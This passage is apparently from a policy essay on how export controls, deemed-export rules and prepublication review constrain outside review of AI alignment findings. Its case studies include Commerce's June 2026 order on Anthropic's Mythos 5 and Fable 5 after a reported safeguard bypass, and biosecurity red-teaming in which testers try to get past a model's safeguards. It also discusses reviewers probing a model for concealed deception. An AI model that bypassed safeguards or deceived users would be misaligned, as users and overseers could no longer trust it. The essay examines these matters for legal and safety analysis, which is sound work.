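The ministry intends to make that permission easy to get in many cases. Its spokesperson told journalists in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that open-source releases of AI technology would receive automatic licences, with approval essentially on filing, as would joint research and development that uses overseas resources. Automatic licences for joint research could help a Chinese company replicate a restricted finding with a foreign laboratory before either of them published it, which the US exclusion does not provide for. They would presumably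 not be available for banned technologies, which include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code.

Foreign reviewers could also test a model without receiving it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the proposals exclude access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but cover deploying abroad any model that contains restricted technology. A reviewer in Singapore could therefore send prompts to a restricted model in China without an export licence. If the reviewer needed to study the model's internals on a server in Singapore, the company would need permission to send the weights.

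Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the proposed technologies. Under the announcement, this duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, changes of control and any other case the ministry specifies. Only letting a foreign critic read a confidential method does not fit any of the first three well, so it is unclear whether the company would have to register.

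Early registrations seem to have been quick. Within a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). But the treatment of two prominent companies is a poor guide to how officials would handle a small laboratory, or a safety finding that embarrassed a national champion.

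### Too broad or too narrow?

Scientists mostly welcomed Reagan's directive, but some doubted that it protected them enough. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole. The obvious weak point is the exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes", because export control law is statutory and officials could use it to restrict a project they had left unclassified. The physics magazine's editorial was more hopeful. It granted that the policy had yet to prove itself in practice, but considered it a milestone that scientists had fought hard to win.

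Commerce has partly closed the gap by writing the exclusion into the export rules. Its 2015 proposal, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, described the exclusion of published information and fundamental research as a long-standing position that BIS and the State Department would keep. A regulation is still easier to change than a statute, and the exceptions for encryption and firearm files show that Commerce is willing to control some published material.

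People who worry about AI proliferation have the opposite complaint, that the exclusion covers open research however dangerous it is. A researcher who finds a much cheaper way to train powerful models can publish it without a licence. MIRI's draft treaty would instead prohibit some research outright. Defenders of the exclusion can cite the Corson report, which found that open science contributed little to Soviet gains. They can add that secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.

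The Corson evidence is a weak guide to AI, though. It concerned the Soviet Union in 1982, where engineers usually needed factories, materials and years of practice to turn a paper into a weapon. A company that already has the chips and staff could try a published training recipe the same week. Reagan's directive itself warned that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry worked more closely together. These are reasons to think harder about which recipes to publish, and possibly to control a few of them, but they don't justify restricting alignment claims that contain no recipe.

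The exclusion is too narrow for outside review because researchers can lose it by being careful. Extending it to every confidential safety review would be risky, since a company could call almost any transfer of technology to a foreign partner a review. Commerce could instead create a licence exception, a standing permission that exporters can use without applying each time, as it already has for some encryption products. It could limit the exception to named reviewers in approved countries who may not pass the material on, and require the company to let the reviewers publish their conclusions. That last condition would make the exception of little use to a company that only wanted to share technology with a partner.

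## The deemed-export rule

US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, if an American engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled process to a Canadian at the next desk, the conversation counts as an export to Canada. Many of the people best qualified to check an alignment finding are foreigners living in the United States, so a company may need a licence before showing one of them a document in its own office.

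The deemed-export rule, in section 734.13 of the EAR (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Part 734*), covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. The rule does not cover object code, the form that a computer runs. A company can therefore let a foreign visitor use a program on its premises but may need a licence to show the visitor its source code.

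### What counts as a release

A company releases technology when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or learns it in conversation or in writing. This can happen without anyone handing over a file, for example through a short discussion at a whiteboard or a training script left open on a monitor. A data centre tour where visitors see only closed cabinets is not a release, because the cabinets don't show how the machines work.

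A company that needs a licence to show a reviewer some files also needs one to give the reviewer a password that it knows will open them. A company can store strongly encrypted files on a server in Dublin without exporting them, provided that it meets certain technical conditions and gives nobody else the key. But once a reviewer in Dublin has the key and reads the files, the company has released their contents.

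Remote use of a model is easier to allow. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the bureau has long held that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on a US server, provided they cannot download the software or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. A rule of November 2026 narrows that position for data centres that supply very large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. A tester in London who sends a few thousand prompts to a model in California uses far less computing power than that.

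### Which nationality counts

US citizens are not foreign persons, so the deemed-export rule does not apply to them. According to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, it also does not apply to lawful permanent residents or to people with certain protected immigration status, such as refugees. Someone on a student or work visa is a foreign person, however long they have lived in the country.

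The company then has to work out which country it would be exporting to. Under the EAR, it is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The State Department's ITAR are stricter. As Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, they count every country where the person has ever held citizenship, as well as any country of permanent residency. Take a researcher who was born a Chinese citizen, became a Canadian and now works in California on a visa. A release to this researcher is an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and China under the ITAR.

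The obligation can also apply abroad. If a British institute receives controlled technology from a US company and shows it to an employee from a third country, that may be a "deemed reexport" to the employee's country. The EAR exempt many such cases, but the institute has to check whether its own case qualifies. For example, a case can be exempt when the institute may lawfully have the technology and knows that the United States would have allowed its export to the employee's country without a licence.

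### What is on the control list

A deemed export needs a licence only if the company would need one to send the same technology to the foreign recipient's home country. That depends largely on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99 and usually need no licence. Companies must still avoid embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and forbidden uses such as weapons programmes.

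Most of the AI entries are for hardware. They include advanced chips (code 3A090), computers that contain them (4A090), and related software and technology. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, attributes the lack of substantial software controls to doubts about whether they would work and describes the existing controls as narrow. An alignment study rarely explains how to make a chip, so these entries seldom affect it.

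For 22 months the list also covered some model weights. In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created code 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, which developers do not let the public download. The threshold was 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations in training.

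The rule had wide exemptions. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it did not cover open-weight models or closed models below the threshold. Another firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explained that a closed model above the threshold was also exempt if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export even the controlled weights under a standing licence exception, though not to arms-embargoed countries. These exemptions meant that the rule largely did not apply to models that a foreign rival could already match by downloading an open-weight model. The new code covered only weights, so a company could have needed a licence to share its model's weights with a foreign reviewer but not to describe how it had trained the model.

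Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed that the rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as if it were not. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, so a promise of non-enforcement might not protect them.

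The Commerce Department ended the uncertainty on 19 November 2026, when its Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and said that the government had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that code 4E091 no longer exists.

The list now has no entry specifically for the weights of general-purpose models or the recipes that produce them. A confidential training recipe is therefore probably EAR99, unless it contains listed information about something else, such as chip design. Commerce can still send one company a letter requiring a licence, as it did in June 2026 for two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

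### The prosecution of J. Reece Roth

The best-known prosecution of an academic for sharing research with foreign students is that of J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville and an expert on plasmas, which are electrically charged gases. A local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, won a US Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators for small military drones. These devices use plasma instead of moving flaps to control the air over a wing. Roth worked on the project as a subcontractor.

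Roth gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to the project's technical data and equipment. The university's export control officer warned him that the work was restricted. In 2006 he nevertheless travelled to China to lecture, carrying project data, and had more emailed to him there through a Chinese professor's account. Federal agents searched his belongings when he came home.

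In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, exporting military technical data without a licence, and wire fraud. In July 2009 a judge sentenced him, aged 71, to four years in prison. Roth appealed, arguing among other things that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the data was on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of controlled weapons and related data. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions, ruling that it was enough that he had known his conduct was unlawful.

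None of the data was classified, and prosecutors did not charge Roth with spying. Showing the data to students in his own research group was still an export. But the case involved a weapons contract under the ITAR, and Roth had ignored an explicit warning. An alignment researcher who discusses an unlisted training method with a foreign student is in a very different position. A careful company has more reason to worry about an honest mistake, since civil penalties for export violations do not require proof that anyone meant to break the law.

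### Tests for biological risk

The control list does include biology, where the rule can obstruct safety testing. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers question a model at length, set it tasks that resemble steps in a weapons project, and try to get past its safeguards. Few people have the expertise to do this, and many of them are not American. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that a company can break export law by running such a test, even in good faith and entirely inside the United States.

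An American tester may need authorisation to share several kinds of unpublished information with a foreign colleague. The EAR restrict information about how to produce certain pathogens and toxins, including Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin. The ITAR restrict information about biological agents designed or modified for military use, so even an informal conversation about how a model might help to weaponise anthrax could need authorisation. The restrictions can apply to the tester's prompts, the model's answers and any report that quotes them.

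Several exemptions look as if they should help, but each has a gap.

| Exemption | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Published information and fundamental research | The information is already public, or the researchers are free to publish it | A company's test results are confidential, or the model has combined public facts into something new |
| EAR treatment of the Australia Group, 43 members that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons | The colleague is, for example, British | The colleague is, for example, South African |
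| EAR exception for government work | A foreign government agency is doing official biodefence work with the United States or an ally | The evaluator is a private company |
| ITAR exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia | The data concerns some other military technology | The data concerns biological agents |

If no exemption applies, the company must apply for a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues note that this can take a month or more, while companies under competitive pressure try to finish their tests in weeks. A company could delay its model, use only American testers, or test less. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated exchanges with named foreign partners, so a company that plans ahead can avoid some of the delay. This does not help when a test produces a surprising result and the best person to interpret it is not named in the authorisation.

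Another EAR provision forbids Americans, wherever they are, from providing services that they know may assist the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that getting a model to describe part of a weapon in order to fix the model plainly should not count. They want the Commerce Department to confirm this, because researchers may not want to rely on their own reading of the rule when they could go to prison for violating it.

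Bloomfield and colleagues do not name a test that a company cancelled or weakened because of these rules. Their best evidence of a practical problem is that OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That permission would save it money and time, but the rules do apply to such tests, so its complaint is credible even though nobody knows how much testing has been lost.

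Export law also gives companies a reason to test whether their models can explain controlled biology, because a company might be responsible for an illegal export if a model it released did so for foreign users. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want a narrow exception rather than a general exemption for AI companies. Under this exception, approved organisations could work with foreign specialists from low-risk countries if they screened their staff, kept records for the government and accepted audits.

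### Who exports when a model answers?

The exporter is usually easy to identify, because a person or a company decides to send something. But when a foreign user asks an American company's model a question and the answer contains controlled technology, nobody at the company has chosen to send that information or even seen it.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the exporter is probably the company that built and deployed the model. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" what leaves the country. The foreign user is the recipient, while the company decides who may use the model and what safeguards it has. Even if the user tricked the model into answering, the company might face a civil penalty. The argument covers only models that a company runs itself, because once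 people have downloaded the weights, the developer no longer controls who uses the model or what they ask it.

The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of military technology, without trying to defeat their safeguards. With help from an ITAR specialist, it judged that every model produced information likely to be controlled in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, and it has kept the categories secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Deciding whether a particular answer is controlled also requires a legal judgement that can take an expert hours.

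Companies often cannot tell a user's location or citizenship, so they cannot reliably apply the rules to each answer. They know much more about their staff and outside evaluators, but those people may use unreleased models that are more capable and have fewer safeguards, which makes an answer containing controlled information more likely. If a British evaluator working in California receives such an answer, the company may have made a deemed export to Britain. If an American evaluator receives it and forwards it to the British one, the American has probably made the export. A Just Security article recommends that companies adopt technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use to record who has access to what and to train staff in the rules. When the article appeared, neither Commerce nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on who the exporter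 is.

### Three reviewers read one report

Suppose a US company believes it has found a training method that stops a model from deceiving its users. It writes a 40-page report with the claim and the test results, attaches a 12-page training recipe, and asks three people to look for mistakes. The reviewers are a US citizen in Boston, a Chinese-born Canadian in California, and a British citizen in London.

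The company can usually send the 40 pages to all three recipients. Only the recipe is likely to count as "technology" under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the company does not intend to publish it.

| Reviewer | What the company does by sharing the recipe | Licence under the current list | Licence if Commerce required one for every destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Boston | Nothing that counts as an export | No | No |
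| Canadian citizen in California | Makes a deemed export to Canada | Probably not | Yes |
| British citizen in London | Exports to Britain | Probably not | Yes |

Today all three reviewers can probably read everything, once the company has classified the recipe and checked that neither foreign reviewer is on a blacklist or works for someone who is. A cautious company might skip that work and send the recipe only to the reviewer in Boston, but it would lose two critics for no legal reason.

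The Commerce Department could change this immediately by sending the company a letter. The company would then need licences to share the recipe with the reviewers in California and London but not with the one in Boston, even if the Boston reviewer had the weakest security of the three. If the Canadian reviewer later became a US permanent resident, the company could share the recipe with that reviewer without a licence, even if nothing else had changed.

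Suppose the company adds an appendix in which the model, under test, explains how to produce a toxin on the control list. Canada and Britain both belong to the Australia Group, so the company may still not need a licence under the EAR. If the appendix instead describes an agent modified for military use, the company needs the State Department's permission to show it to either foreign reviewer, and for the Canadian that permission must also cover export to China. The simplest solution is to remove the appendix, since none of the reviewers needs it to judge whether the training method stops deception.

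## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, its two most capable models at the time. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

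A licence requirement for every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce usually uses these letters to restrict sales of semiconductors or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. A public rule often follows. The chipmaker Nvidia received such letters about its exports to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

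### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had warned that Mythos was good at hacking and had kept it from wide release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against that use. In the preceding weeks, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped Anthropic try to break those safeguards, for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had also approved the release.

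*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the order to a researcher at Amazon who reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the report to officials. In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

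That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Commerce to explain its legal authority, its technical evaluations and what Anthropic had to do to restore access. Rep. Sam Liccardo's office announced the request in *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

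Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). The order had lasted 18 days.

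### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The law firm Mayer Brown says in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear a factual basis. If the bypass gave Fable's users the abilities that Anthropic had held back in Mythos, a foreign intelligence service might have obtained them by opening an account. Officials who believed this had good reason to act at once, because they could not take back anything a spy had already learned.

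Anthropic replied the same day that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It had watched a demonstration of the technique and read a report that it believed was the basis of the order. By its account, the technique had uncovered a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had never promised perfect safeguards. It expected people to find narrow ways around them and relied on monitoring to catch anyone who did. None of its testers had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt essentially all new frontier releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in statute.

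Anthropic had an obvious commercial motive to call the bypass minor, and officials may have known more than they told the company. But Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers* that nearly a week after the order, the government had still given no official explanation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. Without published evidence, outsiders could not tell how much the bypass and the earlier dispute had each contributed to the order.

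### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Lutnick also relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

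Section 744.22(b) is a poor fit for a worldwide ban because it concerns military intelligence, and the ban also covers customers such as Canadian programmers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out that Lutnick had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He could have argued that a spy can pose as a Canadian customer, but that risk is a reason to check customers' identities.

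The statute fits better because it concerns the technology rather than its destination, but it raises a procedural question. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four House members asked whether, if Commerce meant to apply the control generally, it would seek public comment and consult other agencies, which they said section 4817(b)(2) required. In July, the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law had not required one (S&P Global, 2026).

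Both grounds also depend on the model being something Commerce can control. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. To count as "technology" under the EAR, the models had to be required for some other item, and Lutnick did not say which one. The regulatory definition does include the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before AI models like these existed.

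Lawfare suggested a better argument for the government, that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a tool that breaks into computers, may themselves be controlled technology. Whether that justified blocking the whole model would depend on how well Anthropic's filters stopped those answers, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about that.

### Is using a model an export?

Anthropic's customers used the models by sending prompts to a server and getting text back, without receiving a copy of either model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that such remote use is not an export. Companies relied widely on those opinions, and the bureau still had them on its website when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June. The order nevertheless treated remote access as a release of technology, which needs a licence like any other export.

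Officials could reply that the distinction between exporting a technology and giving people access to it has become artificial. A foreign agency looking for weaknesses in a power company's network gets most of what it needs from a model's answers, wherever the weights are. Reddie therefore expects the distinction to keep eroding. This is a good reason to change the law, but it does not show that the law had already changed. Members of Congress had introduced the Remote Access Security Act to let the bureau regulate remote access, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have.

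The Harvard Law Review essay suggested a different defence, that the exemption for published software covered Fable because it was already so widely available. This defence looks weaker because the public could use Fable but couldn't download it and pass it on.

The best-known customer challenge to the order came from Legion LegalTech, which makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers in San Jose, California. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, describing the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and two other statutes, and sought a preliminary injunction (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech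 sues US*, 2026). Press coverage seems to have stopped at the filing, and no ruling has come to light. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the court may have had little left to decide.

The Remote Access Security Act was still pending on 30 June, and there is no sign of a vote since. Commerce's interim rule on remote access, issued in November, covers computing power, not the use of models. Morrison Foerster notes that the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The legal question that the June order raised therefore remains open, and a company that receives a similar letter will probably comply before disputing it, as Anthropic did.

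### Evaluators and foreign safety staff

Under the order, Anthropic's foreign safety researchers could not use Mythos 5 for 14 days or Fable 5 for 18 unless Commerce gave them a licence. Its American researchers could legally keep using both models. It is unclear how much work stopped. Anthropic, Reuters and Mayer Brown did not name any safety study that the order delayed or any evaluator who lost access.

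Some of the order's effects on outsiders can be inferred from its terms. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, but after 12 June its British staff in London would have needed a licence to send the model even one prompt. The exemption of 26 June probably did not help them, because Anthropic described the partners who regained Mythos 5 as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The institute is part of the British government and does not operate such infrastructure. The order allowed American evaluators to continue, but they could do so only if Anthropic restored the access it had just cut off for every customer.

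This was a bad time to lose outside testers because Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not get from other public models. An experienced team could have checked by running the same tasks on Fable, with and without the bypass, and on two or three competing models, and the British institute already knew Fable's safeguards well. The experts who wrote to Lutnick that Sunday could not run the comparison because Anthropic had switched Fable off two days earlier.

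The order may also discourage people from reporting what they find. Most testers want a company to fix a weakness, and some will hesitate to tell officials if hundreds of millions of people, including themselves, could lose access to the model as a result. Companies may also become more selective about who tests their models. There is no direct evidence of either effect so far. The opposite risk is that officials ignore a serious warning from outside, which Commerce did not do in June.

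### A review team of mixed nationality

Suppose a company claims that its new model does not deceive users during long tasks, and gives six outsiders 30 days to check. Two are US citizens and one is a permanent resident. The others are an Indian doctoral student in Boston, a Canadian engineer in California and a British psychologist in London, who designed the main test. On day 12, the company receives a letter like the one Anthropic received.

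A company can check the nationality of six reviewers it has already vetted, so it does not have to shut them all out, whereas Anthropic could not check all its customers in an afternoon. The permanent resident counts as a US person, so three of the six reviewers can continue.

| Task | The three US persons | The three foreign reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Read the company's claim and its test counts | Continue | Probably continue |
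| Send prompts to the model | Continue | Stop until they have a licence |
| Study the weights | Continue | Stop until they have a licence |
| Read transcripts that colleagues produce | Continue | Probably continue, unless an answer contains controlled information |
| Read the training recipe | Continue | Depends on whether the letter covers it |

If the order lasted 18 days, as in June, the foreign reviewers would get the model back on day 30, when the review was due to end. An ordinary licence can take a month or more, so applying for one might not help. The psychologist could still tell the American reviewers what to type and how to score the replies, but she would have to judge the model from transcripts. She could not follow up an odd answer herself, which is often how testers find concealed behaviour. A cautious lawyer might withhold even the transcripts from her, because a model's answers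 can arguably count as technology.

The remaining three might then find no deception and sign the report. Readers would not know whether the model was honest or the team had never run the best test properly. The report should therefore name the tests that the team could not finish and explain why. The contract can also extend the deadline if an order interrupts the work and require the company to maintain access for everyone who may lawfully continue. Otherwise a company that disliked the early results could use the letter as an excuse to end the review.

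A team can also prepare for an export order by making sure at least one US person knows how to run each test. The training takes a few days and would have saved most of the psychologist's work. It would not replace the judgement of foreign specialists, and the possibility of an order is a poor reason to recruit only Americans, since one may never come.

Commerce could also exempt a named review team from the first day of any future order. Its letter of 26 June exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees, so it can evidently write such an exemption. Officials would then have some say over who reviews a model, which is awkward if the reviewers' findings might embarrass the government. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control based on the technical features that worry it, using a temporary category on the control list. Companies would at least know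 in advance which models might need a licence, and could apply for licences for their foreign reviewers before testing began.

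## Prepublication review of government secrets

The US government requires many of its employees to submit their writing for clearance before they publish it. This prepublication review covers millions of intelligence employees and military personnel, according to *Edgar v. Haines*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's page about its lawsuit against the system. The reviewers check for secrets but not for accuracy, so clearance is no substitute for outside review. An alignment researcher who accepts classified information from a security agency can come under the same duty. The rules also show what happens when one body decides what its critics may publish.

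### What the CIA and the Defense Department require

Everyone who works for the CIA signs a lifelong secrecy agreement. Besides books, officers must submit speeches, academic papers, CVs and even tattoos for review, according to the CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board*. They need approval before showing a draft to a co-author, an editor or a relative. They can write freely about gardening but need clearance to write about scientific developments in an intelligence context.

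The Defense Department has its own review system. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit described both agencies' rules at the time.

| | CIA | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Who must submit | Current and former officers, and contractors | Current, former and retired staff, contractors and service members who have had access to the department's information |
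| What they submit | Anything that mentions the CIA or intelligence activities, on subjects where they had access to classified information | Official information about military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to the department |
| What a reviewer may delete | Classified information | Classified, export-controlled and other protected information, and unclassified details that could together expose a secret |
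| Time | 30 days as a general rule, longer for complex work | Authors should allow 10 working days for a paper and 30 for a book |
| Appeal | Within the CIA | Within the department |

A Defense Department reviewer could therefore delete an unclassified training recipe that export law controls, while a CIA reviewer could not. Either agency may also send a manuscript to other agencies whose secrets it might contain, which adds time. The Justice Department's *Prepublication Review* regulation is unusually protective of critics. Its reviewers do not try to delete unclassified statements just because they are embarrassing, and the department has 15 days to decide an appeal.

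### Why the courts allow it

Victor Marchetti resigned from the CIA in 1969 after nearly 14 years, published a novel about a fictional intelligence agency, and began offering magazines an article about his real experiences. The government sued to make him submit his writing for review before publication. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit upheld the secrecy agreement he had signed to get the job. The judges thought the threat of prosecution after a leak did too little to protect such important secrets.

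The court also set limits, because Marchetti still had a right to free speech. The CIA could block only information that was classified and not yet public, and it had to respond to a submission within 30 days. An author who disagreed could go to court, but the judges would decide only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public, not whether it deserved to be secret.

Judge Craven agreed with the outcome but objected to that last restriction. He would have presumed that a classification was reasonable and let the author try to prove otherwise, since protecting real secrets does not require courts to protect "the frivolous and the absurd". The later history of Marchetti's book supports Craven. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, the government first ordered 339 deletions, then reduced them to 168 after negotiating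 with Marchetti's lawyers, which suggests that it had probably asked for too many.

Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ordered him to give the government all his profits from it. The majority reasoned that an officer who relies on his own judgement may publish a detail he thinks is harmless but the CIA, which knows more, would recognise as dangerous. The CIA's director had testified that foreign sources were becoming nervous about working with an agency that could not control its former staff.

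Justice Stevens, joined by two colleagues, pointed out that the CIA would have had to clear Snepp's book unchanged, so the profits came from legitimate writing and not from the breach. He also warned that an agency could use its review to delay a critical book, or persuade the author to soften it more than secrecy required. The majority had decided the case without full briefing or argument. Stevens's objection to the penalty seems strong, but the majority's point about judgement is hard to dismiss, and it applies to AI companies too. A researcher who knows one project well may not recognise a detail that would give a rival the missing information about another.

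By 2019 the system had grown a good deal, and five former employees challenged all of it in the *Edgar* case. They argued that the rules covered too much writing and too many people, gave reviewers vague grounds for deletion, and set no binding deadlines. The Fourth Circuit accepted that the system had discouraged some of them from writing, but found it reasonable. It compared the process to a funnel, in which authors have to submit a lot so that reviewers can find the few passages that are secret. It also allowed reviewers to delete classified information that had already appeared in the press, because a former official who repeats a rumour can confirm it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022.

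In *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to Intelligence Agencies Unconstitutional Censorship Systems*, the Knight Institute's director, Jameel Jaffer, accepted that the government may protect real secrets but complained that the system "fails to limit the discretion of government censors". The ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines Reply to Brief in Opposition* (2022) argued that the *Snepp* decision approved one man's contract but did not endorse every later set of rules. The lawyer Kel McClanahan told Federal News Network, "There's no disincentive to over redact." A reviewer may get into serious trouble for letting a secret through but usually risks only annoying the author by deleting a harmless paragraph.

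### How long review takes

Four of the five people who sued had submitted books, and their complaint gives some idea of the delays.

| Author | Agency that received the book | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Timothy Edgar | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | About 3 months |
| Richard Immerman | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | About 6 months |
| Mark Fallon | Defense Department | About 7 months |
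| Melvin Goodman | CIA | 11 months |

These are the allegations of people who sued, so they are not typical. The CIA had usually cleared Goodman's earlier books in under two months. But all four waits were longer than the 30 days in *Marchetti*, and the CIA now warns that even a routine request may take several weeks or months. Immerman appealed and eventually published about 80 per cent of what the agencies had first deleted. Edgar did not contest his deletions, partly because he wanted to stay on good terms with the reviewers.

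Submission figures are harder to find. Submissions rose enough in the early 2000s that the CIA set up a full-time review board in 2007, according to Intelligence Community News' *How the CIA's Publications Review Board safeguards the nation*.

### What the government can classify

Prepublication review depends on an author having made a promise to the government. Most alignment researchers have made none, and the government cannot simply classify their work. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most classification and applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. The order also bars the classification of basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

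The order's subject categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems, so a study of how to defeat a model's safeguards could easily fit. Ownership is the greater obstacle to classification. If a company pays its own staff to discover that a safety test misses deception, officials cannot classify the discovery just because they find it alarming. They can classify a report by government scientists who test the same model, or results that a company produces under a defence contract. Under Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research, agencies were to use classification when federally funded science needed control.

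The protection for basic research may be weaker than it looks. A general theory of why models deceive people is basic research, but as governments come to treat advanced AI as a military technology, officials will find it easier to argue that the theory is clearly related to national security. The ownership rule would still be an obstacle for private work.

### The hydrogen bomb article

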